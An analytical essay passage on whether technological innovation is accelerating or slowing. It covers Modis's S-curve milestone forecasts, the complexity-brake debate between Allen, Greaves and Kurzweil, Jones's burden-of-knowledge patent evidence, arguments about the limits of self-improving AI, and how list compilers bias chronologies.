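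Do the Math's *You Call this Progress?* looks at the same shift towards refinement and draws the opposite conclusion from Smart. Its author lists computers on local networks, mobile phones and lasers among the things that existed before he was born, and treats GPS as a space-based refinement of LORAN, an older navigation system that also timed radio signals. He grants that the internet has been transformative but sees "more an era of hard work than of inspiration". Smart and Huebner would probably agree on much of this history too. They disagree on how much a thousand refinements are worth compared with one new field, and a count that gives every item equal weight can't settle that.

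### Modis's S-curve

Modis told Adler that change was now as fast as it would ever be, and that the future held about as much change as the past. He had already published the basis for these claims in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), which used the spacing of the greatest turning points in history, from the big bang to the Internet. He pooled 302 dates from 13 lists and grouped them into 28 milestones.

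To turn dates into a quantity, he defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important. This gives

ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity that a milestone adds, I is the common importance and ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone. A milestone followed by another after 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 100. Modis never measures complexity separately. It is just the inverse of the gap, so his forecasts are really about how far apart great milestones will be.

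Because the gaps range from billions of years to decades, he plotted complexity against the milestone's number, n, instead of its date. He fitted the slope of an S-curve:

ΔC = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀)))(1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

Here M is the total complexity there will ever be, α sets how steep the curve is and n₀ is the midpoint. The best fit put n₀ at 27.89, just before milestone 28 (the Internet and the sequencing of genomes). Modis converted this to a date of about 1990. After the midpoint, the gaps between milestones lengthen much as they shortened before it, to 38 years, then 45, 69 and 124.

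Modis compared this S-curve with an exponential fit, in which each gap is about 47% as long as the one before. He reported a "confidence level" of 70% for the S-curve and 30% for the exponential. These percentages measure how well each curve fits, not the odds that it is correct. If the exponential were true, random errors would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one he found about 30% of the time, so neither curve fails by ordinary standards. The S-curve fits noticeably better with only one extra constant, which would be strong evidence for it if the error estimates were sound. But Modis arbitrarily assigned an average error to milestones that had only one entry, including those of the last 100 years. He also added a list of his own because the others mostly neglected the twentieth century. The two curves differ most on these recent milestones.

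One of the journal's reviewers pointed Modis to a list of 13 transitions by Richard Coren. Modis fitted an S-curve to it and got a midpoint around 1860. He considered the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good, though fortuitous. The 130-year gap is tiny on the scale of the universe, but it is the difference between innovation having slowed since the age of steam and having only just peaked.

### How Modis differs from Huebner

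Modis's peak comes more than a century after Huebner's 1873 peak, but much of the gap arises because Huebner divided by population and Modis did not. Before that division, Huebner's fitted total peaks around 1980, only a decade before Modis's date. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) describes the issue as a decline in the percentage of the world's population who produce innovations. This diagnosis is milder than Huebner's, because that percentage can fall without any innovator finding it harder to innovate.

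The larger disagreement is about how much remains. Modis's constants imply that by 1995 the world had accumulated 52% of all the complexity it ever will. The share reaches 70% at the next milestone (about 2033), 84% at the one after that (about 2078) and 92% at the third (about 2147). His 2002 paper put these dates five years later because it counted from 2000 instead of from the last milestone, in 1995. His later work uses 2033. Huebner put the world at 85% in 2004 and expected 95% in 2038. Modis's curve reaches roughly Huebner's 2004 level about three quarters of a century later.

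Whether this decline is slow depends on the timescale, though. More than four fifths of the change that lay ahead in 1995 would arrive by 2147. Like Huebner's bell curve, Modis's S-curve is symmetrical because he chose a symmetrical formula. Data from the rising side cannot show that the falling side will mirror it.

The comparison between Modis's two curves also has less bearing on Kurzweil than it seems to. An exponential in milestone number is much more extreme than an exponential in time. If every gap between milestones is 47% of the last, infinitely many milestones fit into a finite period, and on Modis's figures they would all have arrived by about 2020. If the number of milestones to date instead grew by a fixed percentage each year, the gaps would keep shrinking but the milestones would never run out. Modis did not test that pattern, so rejecting his exponential ruled out a runaway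 singularity but not steady exponential growth.

### What happened to the forecast

Modis revisited the question with twenty more years of data in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The S-curve predicted the next one around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

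AI then arrived early, and Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted its emergence in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. He refitted the curve to human history alone, starting with the domestication of fire. The table shows the most recent milestones from Modis (2026), *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, with dates converted from his "years before 2000".

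| Milestone | Date | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27 to 29 (forecast) |

The 28-year gap before AI is a problem for the 2002 forecast. On that curve, the shortest gap is about 38 years, when the rate of change peaks, and the gaps get longer afterward. The rate of change after 1995, as Modis measures it, was therefore higher than the maximum on his curve. The 2025 fit accommodates this by moving the midpoint to about three quarters of the way from the Internet to AI and lowering the shortest possible gap to about 26 years.

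No gap in the table is longer than the one before it. The recent gaps shrink less regularly than the older ones, which is what Modis means by a slowing of the compression, but the decline appears only in the extrapolated part of the curve. The result also depends on what he counts as a milestone. He put social media, which was widespread well before 2023, in the same milestone as AI. A separate entry for social media around 2008 would have supplied one of the milestones that the exponential curve predicts but the table lacks.

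Modis has also moved the date of the peak over time. In 2002 he placed it around 1990, and in 2005 he told Adler that the world was at the peak. AAI Foresight's *Tech Breakthroughs and Breakdowns; No Singularity; and more* quotes his view from 2022 that complexity would probably start to decrease "sometime in the not too distant future". The 2025 article puts the maximum "around our times" and the next milestones at about 2052, 2092 and 2163. The date could shift like this near a real peak, because the top of a bell curve is flat and hard to date. It could also shift if the process is still accelerating and someone fits a new S-curve to it every few years. It will be easier to tell which is happening by mid-century, and a milestone of this size well before 2050 would be strong evidence against the current fit.

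Modis has also changed what the curve describes. In 2002 the bell curve showed the rate at which complexity grows, so complexity would keep increasing after the peak, but more slowly. In the recent articles the same curve shows complexity itself, and the accumulated total is entropy, a measure of disorder. The prediction has therefore gone from a slowdown in change to a decline in society's complexity, which is a much stronger claim. The spacing of milestones supports at most the first prediction. Modis acknowledges that the link between complexity and entropy depends on his particular definitions, and that the milestone method is approximate.

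He also suggests a cause that Huebner did not consider, the slowdown in population growth. By his fit, the annual increase in world population peaked in 1997, and he finds that its curve runs 23 to 25 years ahead of the complexity curve, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. He says this doesn't prove causation, and it is weak evidence, because almost any two bell curves of similar width will line up with the right choice of delay. But the mechanism is reasonable. If more people produce more innovations, a slowdown in population growth will slow the growth of innovation, even if technology has no ceiling.

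## The complexity brake: why deeper knowledge may slow discovery

Innovation can also slow without reaching a limit if each discovery takes more effort than the one before. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves called this the complexity brake and used it to argue against Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 essay in *Technology Review*. Where Huebner had counted innovations, they argued mainly from brain science, a field Allen had been funding through his own research institute since 2003.

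### Allen and Greaves's argument

Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045. Allen and Greaves thought that it might happen one day, but much later. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post on the dispute, and *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments, both excerpt the essay. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. Better hardware is not enough. Today's software would only run faster on it, so people also have to write smarter software.
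2. To write that software, they first need a scientific understanding of human cognition, and they have barely begun to acquire one.
3. Such understanding comes irregularly. Insights arrive unpredictably between long stretches of laboratory work, and sometimes a new theory makes scientists reopen questions they thought they had settled.
4. Each advance reveals more to explain. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become.
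5. Understanding will therefore not accelerate in the way that a singularity in 2045 requires, and the date recedes.

The weakest part of the complexity brake argument is the claim that AI has to wait for a science of cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of them to succeed by 2045. They argued against duplication by comparing it to simulating a bird's flight, which would require knowing how the bird's parts work together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy.

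Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. A simulation doesn't need a theory of what the whole system is doing, but it does need rules for how each part behaves, which a scan alone doesn't supply. Developers building AI from scratch have since made a lot of progress without much theory of cognition.

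The brake could still be real even if AI can bypass neuroscience. Allen and Greaves wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", and *The Complexity Brake*, a blog post that quotes the passage at length, suggests that the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One reader objected that Newton had simplified a world that looked hopelessly complex, and another answered that he had exposed complexity nobody knew was there. Newton arguably did both, and the question is which effect is larger.

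The strength of the brake depends on how many new questions each answer raises. Suppose a science starts with 100 open questions and each answer raises 0.8 new ones on average. Answering them all would take 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500 answers. If each answer raises 0.95 new questions on average, it would take 2,000, and if each raises one or more, the science never finishes. Engineers may not need every answer, but Allen and Greaves estimated neither how fast questions multiply nor how many answers AI would require, so their conclusion about 2045 doesn't follow from the brake alone. AI Impacts similarly objects that without comparable measures of progress, it is hard to tell whether slow progress will miss a particular date.

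### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only his 2001 essay. He then addressed Allen's argument in detail.

Allen and Greaves had said that accelerating returns is not a physical law and, like other extrapolations, would "work until it doesn't". Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the properties of the whole gas are highly predictable. He argued that individual research projects are similarly unpredictable, while the overall price and performance of information technology follow a smooth path.

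This is a reasonable answer to the point about irregular discovery, since the ups and downs of many independent projects tend to cancel out. But it doesn't answer the argument that deeper knowledge may slow discovery, because averaging removes scatter and leaves any underlying trend in place. The pressure in a leaking tyre, for example, is predictable but still falls. Research projects are also less independent than gas molecules, because a missing theory or instrument can hold up a whole field at once.

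Kurzweil also repeated his argument that new methods take over from exhausted ones, and added that research pressure for the next method grows as researchers see the current one nearing its limits. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* objects that he seems to infer from past solutions that people will solve every future problem. This is a little unfair, since Kurzweil had accepted in 2006 that one must check whether a suitable new method exists. But more pressure for a solution doesn't reduce the effort needed to find it, and Allen and Greaves were disputing how much effort that would take.

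Kurzweil gave a better answer about the brain. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution refined every individual structure and neural circuit. Kurzweil replied that the genome is far too small to specify each one separately. By his figures, the brain has about 100 trillion connections, but the genome encodes its design in only tens of millions of bytes. At 50 million bytes, each byte would have to specify two million connections, so the design must be highly repetitive. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms and pointed to billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum.

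If Kurzweil was right about the genome, there is a finite amount to learn about the brain's inherited design. But a short description can be very hard to work out from its results. A few lines of code can generate the digits of pi, and someone who saw only the digits would struggle to reconstruct the code. Kurzweil granted that the step from genome to brain is not straightforward and that learning adds a lot of information, though he said the same of AI systems. He proposed to study how types of neuron work and how functional modules connect, and to use the results to guide AI, rather than to simulate a whole brain without understanding it, but a complexity brake could slow that research too.

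### Can one benchmark show that software keeps up?

Kurzweil's most concrete evidence concerned algorithms. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute by 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times faster, which together made the solution about 43 million times faster. Over those 15 years, processor performance doubled every 18 months and algorithm performance doubled about once a year.

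The example shows that software can improve faster than hardware. It is much weaker evidence that software generally does, partly because the measured speedup depends on which problem someone picks. Suppose an old algorithm takes n³ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n² steps. The new algorithm is 100 times faster when n is 100 and 10,000 times faster when n is 10,000. A problem that looked hopeless in 1988 will tend to show a very large gain.

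The planning problem was also well defined from the start. Programmers in 1988 knew what counted as a solution and lacked only a fast way to find it, whereas Allen and Greaves were worried about software that nobody yet knew how to specify. The 43,000-fold gain measures output, not how many people worked on the algorithms or whether each further gain took more work than the last. A field with a strong complexity brake could achieve the same gain if enough people joined it.

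### The burden of knowledge

Allen and Greaves said little about how the brake would affect a working scientist, but the economist Benjamin Jones had already supplied a mechanism. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) starts from the fact that nobody is born knowing what earlier generations discovered. As knowledge accumulates, new innovators must either study longer or learn a narrower field. Longer study leaves less of a career for innovation, and narrower expertise makes people more dependent on teams.

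Jones pictured the whole range of knowledge as a circle. An innovator learns a share b of the circle to the current depth D, and pays an education cost of

E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive constant. If knowledge gets twice as deep and the innovator learns the same total amount, b must halve. Suppose an invention draws on 30% of the circle. Someone whose expertise covers 30% can make it alone. When each person covers 15%, it takes two people, and when each covers 10% it takes three.

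Deeper knowledge doesn't always narrow expertise, because innovation pays better in a growing economy and people choose to study more. In Jones's model, if productivity grows at a rate g, the amount each innovator learns grows at g/ε and the depth of knowledge grows at δg, where δ is the rate at which knowledge deepens relative to productivity. Expertise narrows only if δ is greater than 1/ε, meaning that knowledge deepens faster than learning grows. Jones left open whether δ is positive, since a new theory can replace or simplify old ones.

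Jones tested the model on US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25, and among American inventors it grew by 17% a decade. The average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade. Inventors also became about 6% more specialized each decade, which he measured by how often solo inventors changed technological field from one patent to the next.

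The age figure comes from the least representative data. Jones found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a website that required a name and a zip code, but patents listed zip codes only for inventors who had not yet assigned their rights to an employer or anyone else. His sample covered 7.5% of American inventors and overrepresented those who had worked independently, though he found that adjusting for this made little difference. To avoid mistaking experienced inventors for beginners, he counted people as first-time inventors only if they were aged 25 to 35 and first appeared in the data after 1985.

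Team size rose in all 36 technological fields that Jones examined, and teams were larger where the knowledge behind a patent was deeper. He measured depth by tracing a patent's citations back to earlier patents, then to the patents those cited, and so on. Drug patents averaged 2.90 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. Teams could also have grown because communication became cheaper or because people became more willing to list junior colleagues as inventors. But cheaper communication would help both fields, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them.

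Age at first patent, by contrast, barely varied between fields. In 30 of the 36, it was about 29. Jones's model predicts this, even though deeper fields have more to learn. If one field required more education without paying more, people would avoid it, so those who enter deep fields specialize more narrowly instead. This pattern is Jones's best evidence, because rising educational standards alone would not lead us to expect it.

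The delay in starting work is too small to explain much of Huebner's decline. Jones reported that great inventors and Nobel Prize winners made their main contributions about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. Someone who starts at 29 instead of 23 and works until 65 loses a seventh of their career, but Huebner's fitted rate fell by 62% over the same century. If the burden of knowledge caused most of that fall, it must have done so mainly through narrower expertise and larger teams. Jones's measurements of those begin only in 1975, though other studies he cited found co-authorship growing in several sciences, in some cases from as early as 1900.

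Larger teams reduce the number of patents per inventor unless each inventor joins more projects. Jones noted that patents per American research worker had fallen by about half since 1975, and considered this "roughly consistent" with the growth in team size. But teams growing by 17% a decade for 24 years would reduce patents per inventor by only about 30%, so something else must account for much of the fall. Jones mentioned that more researchers may have moved into basic science, where they have less to patent.

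Teams have kept growing at much the same pace. PatentWorld's *The collaborative turn and team size effects on quality* reports an average of 3.2 inventors per US patent in 2025, up from 1.7 in 1976. The share of patents with a single inventor fell from above 50% to under 25%. If inventors had taken part in the same number of patents throughout, the total number of patents divided by the number of inventors would still have fallen by 47%.

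In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation*, Strumsky, Lobo and Tainter (2010) used patents per inventor in the US to examine whether innovation will remain productive enough to solve climate and resource problems, as many economists and politicians assume. They concluded that this optimism "may be unwarranted". Their finding is consistent with a complexity brake, but their measure treats all patents as equal. If a team of four now produces a patent worth twice as much as one that a pair produced before, patents per inventor have halved while the value each inventor creates hasn't changed.

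A fall in patents per inventor could mean that people have more to learn, known as the "burden of knowledge", or that the remaining inventions are harder to make, which economists call "fishing out". Jones's evidence on teams and specialization supports the burden of knowledge, but he accepted that fishing out could also be happening. He saw two ways in which innovation could escape the burden. Accumulated knowledge might become so useful that its benefits outweigh the effort of learning it, or a scientific revolution might simplify what people have to learn. Better teaching would also ease the burden.

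### How a brake differs from a limit

Huebner's economic limit means that few worthwhile discoveries are left, while a complexity brake means that each further discovery takes more effort. Both make the average researcher less productive, but they lead to very different futures if research effort keeps growing.

The table compares two hypothetical worlds. In the world with a limit, only 1,000 innovations are possible, and each unit of effort yields 10% of those that remain. In the world with a brake, the number of possible innovations is unlimited, but the effort each one takes is proportional to the number already found, so the total found is proportional to the square root of the total effort.

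| Total effort so far | Found with a limit | Found with a brake | Average per unit of effort, limit | Average per unit of effort, brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 344 | 200 | 86 | 50 |
| 16 | 815 | 400 | 51 | 25 |
| 64 | 999 | 800 | 16 | 13 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 1 | 3 |

Compare a world with a complexity brake, where every quadrupling of total effort doubles the number of innovations, with a world where more effort eventually adds no innovations. The world with the brake is less innovative for a long time. The average return on effort falls in both worlds, so an observer can't use a falling average to tell which one they are in. But innovation continues in the world with the brake as long as effort keeps growing. If effort grows by 4% a year, total effort quadruples about every 35 years and the number of innovations doubles,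 which is exponential growth of 2% a year.

The brake can also be stronger than this. If each innovation takes a fixed percentage more effort than the last, exponentially growing effort produces only a constant number of innovations a year. The AI researcher François Chollet describes something similar in *The Singularity is not coming*, reporting roughly linear progress in his own field and others he knows. Even then, measures of capability could keep growing exponentially, as in the earlier example of a field with 70 innovations a year.

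Neither kind of brake makes the yearly number of innovations fall while effort grows exponentially. But Huebner's fitted total falls after about 1980, when population, income and education were all rising. If that fall is real, and not a product of his chronology or formula, it suggests a limit or an even steeper brake.

The difference also affects what to expect from slower population growth. If there is a limit to what can be discovered, having fewer researchers only delays reaching it. But if discoveries are getting harder to make, innovation depends on growing research effort and will slow once the world stops adding researchers, even with plenty left to discover. Huebner's rival explanation, the limits of the human brain, is also a brake of this kind.

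### Would self-improving AI escape the brake?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad argues that the rising difficulty of research undermines the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and the remaining fish are deeper and warier. A pond also holds a finite number of fish, but Thorstad's argument requires only that discoveries get harder, not that they run out. As evidence, he cites declines in measured research productivity in drugs, farming and computer chips.

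Thorstad accepts that AI may relieve the burden of knowledge, because it handles large amounts of information well. But he calls fishing out "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake combines the two problems, since it includes both the specialized knowledge that scientists need and the growing complexity of theories. An AI that could master every specialty would relieve the first much more than the second.

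Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to progress modestly beyond current knowledge. He thinks it becomes one when AI has to keep improving over many cycles, because even a small loss in each cycle compounds.

The writer Ramez Naam gave a numerical version of a similar argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.41. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent than itself. The improvement factors are 2^(1/2), 2^(1/4), 2^(1/8) and so on. Their exponents add up to 1, so even an endless series of successors would never more than double the first AI's intelligence.

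Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Branwen mainly criticizes the use of computational complexity theory, which describes how the work an algorithm must do grows with the size of a problem. Allen and Greaves mean a different kind of complexity, but one of Branwen's objections applies to any brake. Naam's series converges because he holds resources fixed. If each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, an AI with access to more computers can still make the next doubling, provided its resources grow quickly enough to meet the rising requirement.

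Branwen also argues that improvement doesn't have to continue forever to produce a singularity, as long as it ends well above the human level. He uses animal brains to show that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem 11 times as clever, while people have 113 times as many as a cat and have transformed the planet. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from diminishing returns that AI will have little effect, but a weaker one to Thorstad, who disputes sustained acceleration over several orders of magnitude.

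Part of their disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in areas including chess, Go and weather prediction. They measured chess and Go performance by Elo rating, which is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in odds. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882. Komodo's rating is only about a sixth higher, but the gap implies that it would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

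## What counts as an innovation: how lists of events decide the answer

The economic limit and the complexity brake are both possible reasons for innovation per person to fall. But Huebner found a worldwide fall by counting the entries in a single book, and a count from a different book might not have shown it. Kurzweil and Modis also used lists of events, and saw a long acceleration in them.

A compiler's choices can push the result either way. Short lists of milestones tend to make change appear to speed up towards the present, while a long chronology with limited space can make innovation per person appear to fall. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest modern comparison, using language models to extract 54,079 innovations from Wikipedia. Its world rate of innovation per person rises until about 1950 and then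 levels off, which contradicts Huebner for the whole twentieth century.

### How compilers shape a chronology

A printed chronology has limited space. Suppose its compiler has room for 200 entries per decade and always picks the 200 most important innovations. In the hypothetical example below, population and the number of innovations per person both double every 50 years.

| Year | Population (billions) | Real innovations per decade | Real innovations per billion people | Entries per decade | Entries per billion people |
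|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 50 | 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 100 | 4 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 50 |

The book includes one innovation in five at the start but only one in 80 at the end, so anyone who divides the entries by population will conclude that people became a quarter as inventive, when they actually became four times as inventive. The compiler followed the same rule throughout, but Huebner's method needs a rule that includes the same share of innovations in every period.

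Huebner's fitted count of events grows from about one a year in 1453 to 22 in 1873, so Bunch and Hellemans did not work to a fixed quota. Over the twentieth century, though, the count grew much more slowly than the population. A fixed quota would have cut the rate per person by 73% between 1900 and 2000, not far from the 62% fall in Huebner's fitted rate. The pattern in recent decades could therefore reflect either compilers running out of space or a real slowdown in innovation, and the count alone can't distinguish between the two.

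Small changes in the threshold for importance also matter, because minor innovations far outnumber major ones. In the model that Buera and colleagues use, an innovation gets recorded if it beats the best existing technique in its field by some multiple, and doubling that multiple cuts the number of entries to a quarter. On that assumption, if the threshold rose by just over 60% during the twentieth century, a constant rate of innovation per person would look like Huebner's decline. That is a lot of drift for compilers trying to be consistent, but it isn't absurd over a century in which technology changed so much.

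The choice of fields can also create a decline. If each field follows an S-curve, a chronology confined to the fields that existed in 1900 will eventually show fewer and fewer innovations, even if new fields more than make up the difference. A compiler who favors new fields creates the opposite bias. Bunch and Hellemans covered computing, but few readers could tell whether they gave software as much space, relative to its importance, as they gave steam engines. In the Wikipedia data, entries for telecommunications and information processing surge in recent decades, so a compiler who covered those fields thinly would lose the most entries at the end of the series, where Huebner's decline is steepest.

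Lists of innovations tend to leave out some recent events and overrepresent others. If recognition takes about 40 years, as Gilfillan estimated, a book published in 2004 would be missing many innovations made after 1964. Slightly less than half of the fall in Huebner's fitted rate had happened by 1964, so this delay could explain much of the later decline but not how it began. The shuttle flights that Huebner singled out in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* probably got so many entries because they were recent news, and a compiler working in 2104 might keep one or two.

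These are all forms of recency bias, which occurs when compilers record recent events more or less fully than old ones. Huebner had no second chronology he could use to check for it.

### Why milestones crowd towards the present

Kurzweil used much shorter lists to argue for acceleration. One of his charts plots key events in the history of life and technology, with how long ago each event happened on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink from billions of years to decades.

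According to the description on 3rabica, a reference site, another version plots 15 lists with between 12 and 47 events each. Modis compiled 13 of them from different sources to reduce bias, and the other two are his own. Using many lists reduces the effect of one person's tastes, but it doesn't help if all the compilers remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past.

The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows how this habit can produce the straight line. People who want to fit all of history on one page, and to include some recent events, often use a timeline marked 10 years ago, 100 years ago, 1,000 years ago and so on. Suppose they spread events evenly along it. If t is the age of one event and T is the age of the event before it, even spacing on a logarithmic scale means that

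T / t = c

where c is the same for every pair. Subtracting 1 from both sides and multiplying by t gives

T − t = (c − 1)t

The gap between events is therefore proportional to their age, which plots as a straight line on log-log axes. The derivation does not use how often important events really happen.

The table shows this for an invented history in which exactly one important event happens every year. The compiler chooses events so that each one listed is three times as old as the next.

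| Age of listed event (years) | Years until the next listed event | Share of events listed in that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2,430 | 1,620 | 1 in 1,620 |
| 810 | 540 | 1 in 540 |
| 270 | 180 | 1 in 180 |
| 90 | 60 | 1 in 60 |
| 30 | 20 | 1 in 20 |

The gaps shrink from 1,620 years to 20 even though history never speeds up. The first two columns would be the same if important events had become ten times as common over the period, or a tenth as common, as long as each interval still contained an event to list.

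Ordinary forgetting is less extreme than this. If compilers include each event with a probability inversely proportional to its age, a constant rate of events again gives a straight line with the same slope on average. A changing rate bends or tilts the line. Real acceleration would therefore affect the line, but measuring it would require knowing how fast compilers forget.

Modis's milestones group older events more coarsely than recent ones. His milestone for 1513 combines the Renaissance, the printing press and the scientific method, which took well over a century. The one for 1949 combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, which came within about a decade of each other. If he had grouped twentieth-century events as coarsely as earlier ones, modern physics, nuclear energy and the Internet might all have been one milestone. Modis assumed that his milestones are equally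 important, so every decision to combine or separate events changes his measure of how fast complexity grew.

The blog post reports that a straight line relating the gaps between Modis's events to their ages explains about 70% of the variation (an R² of 0.7). This is weaker support than it sounds because the fit used ordinary rather than logarithmic scales. The ages run from decades to billions of years, so a few ancient events dominate the fit. The mechanism is still convincing, since Modis's lists plainly get coarser further back in time, but this fit can't show how much of the apparent acceleration the mechanism accounts for.

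Its author had earlier proposed another explanation for the last two thousand years, that breakthroughs had kept pace with population, at about two per century per billion people. If so, the number of breakthroughs per century would rise as population grew, without anyone becoming more inventive. Kurzweil's charts don't divide by population, so they can't rule this out.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, raised the same doubt about his own list. The gap between breakthroughs in computer science seemed to him to halve each time: the first mechanical calculator came in 1623, Charles Babbage's program-controlled computer about two centuries later, the theory and first working computers of 1931–41 a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990. If the pattern continued, another radical change would come by 2015 and the series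 would converge by about 2040. He found a similar speed-up in 40,000 years of human history, but asked whether it was a by-product of how people "allocate memory space to past events".

The rise of deep learning fits the 2015 forecast fairly well. But Schmidhuber got his regular series by leaving out the shifts from relays to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors, which he treated as predictable progress. Kurzweil counted these changes among the great transitions in computing, and the transistor is part of one of Modis's milestones. Schmidhuber's list has so few entries that adding the transistor would break the halving pattern.

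### Kelly's criticism and Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended it to the previous month and found that paradigm-breaking inventions should by then have been about a week apart. That figure depends on where he stopped. If the gap between inventions is proportional to how long ago they occurred, extending the line to within an hour of the present would put them minutes apart.

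Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, generalized the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He argued that the same graph, drawn at almost any earlier date, would have shown change becoming infinitely fast around then. His example was Benjamin Franklin drawing it in 1800. Franklin had died by then, but the argument works for any educated person of the period.

Kelly wrongly called the line on the log-log chart exponential growth, which is straight when only one axis is logarithmic. His conclusion also doesn't hold for a fixed set of events. Suppose the present in the table above is the year 2000, and someone in 1800 plots only the listed events that had already happened. The latest is 70 years old and the one before it is 610 years old, so the gap between them is 540 years. That is 89% of the older event's age, compared with 67% throughout the original table.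 The line would bend, and the recent past would look strangely empty.

The person in 1800 would get a straight line only by adding events from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries that a modern compiler leaves out. They probably would add them because, as the blog post argues, someone living in 1600 would have found as many earth-shattering events in the previous century as people now find in the twentieth. Kelly's argument is therefore a sound criticism of how people make lists, but it does not apply to log-log graphs in general. Chronologies written in 1800 and 1900 could settle much of the dispute. If the milestones in each become more frequent towards the date it was written, selection is responsible for much of the pattern.

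Kurzweil replied to Kelly that extending the line was "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot show future dates, so he would extrapolate only from a chart with an ordinary time axis. He agreed that exponential growth looks the same everywhere along the curve. He wrote that the log-log charts show only that paradigm shifts have accelerated in the past.

Kurzweil's reply is a good answer to Drum, but it doesn't address the more serious problem of how the compilers chose their events. If compilers remember fewer events the further back they look, the chart would show past acceleration whether or not there was any.

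Other researchers have taken the acceleration at face value. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* converts Kurzweil's series into the number of paradigm shifts per year and analyses it with a method Panov had applied to a separate list of "phase transitions". Panov's list probably shares the bias of Kurzweil's, because it covers the same immense span and also ends near the present, and that would make it less useful as a second source of evidence.

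People plainly produced more new technology in the last 500 years than in the 500 before, and the Wikipedia data show a huge rise even after dividing by population. But we can't use the milestone charts to measure the acceleration or to tell whether it continued through the twentieth century, the period Huebner's challenge is about.

### The Wikipedia count

Buera and colleagues started with every English Wikipedia article tagged as science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, screened the articles by title and short description and kept those about devices, methods, processes and engineered systems. For each article it kept, the model recorded when the technology first worked, which country it came from, what kind of inventor made it and what people used it for. The model could use its own knowledge if the article was unclear. The researchers removed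 duplicates and any inventions that were fictional or never realized.

The count ends in 1999 to give Wikipedia's editors time to catch up on recent innovations. This is a sensible precaution, but by Gilfillan's estimate, recognition of innovations made after about 1986 would still be incomplete.

The number of innovations rises sharply from the eighteenth century. The world rate per person appears only in the appendix, as innovations over the previous 50 years per million people. It also rises, then levels off in the second half of the twentieth century. The researchers attribute the leveling off to population growth catching up with the growth in innovations, partly in countries with few recorded innovations.

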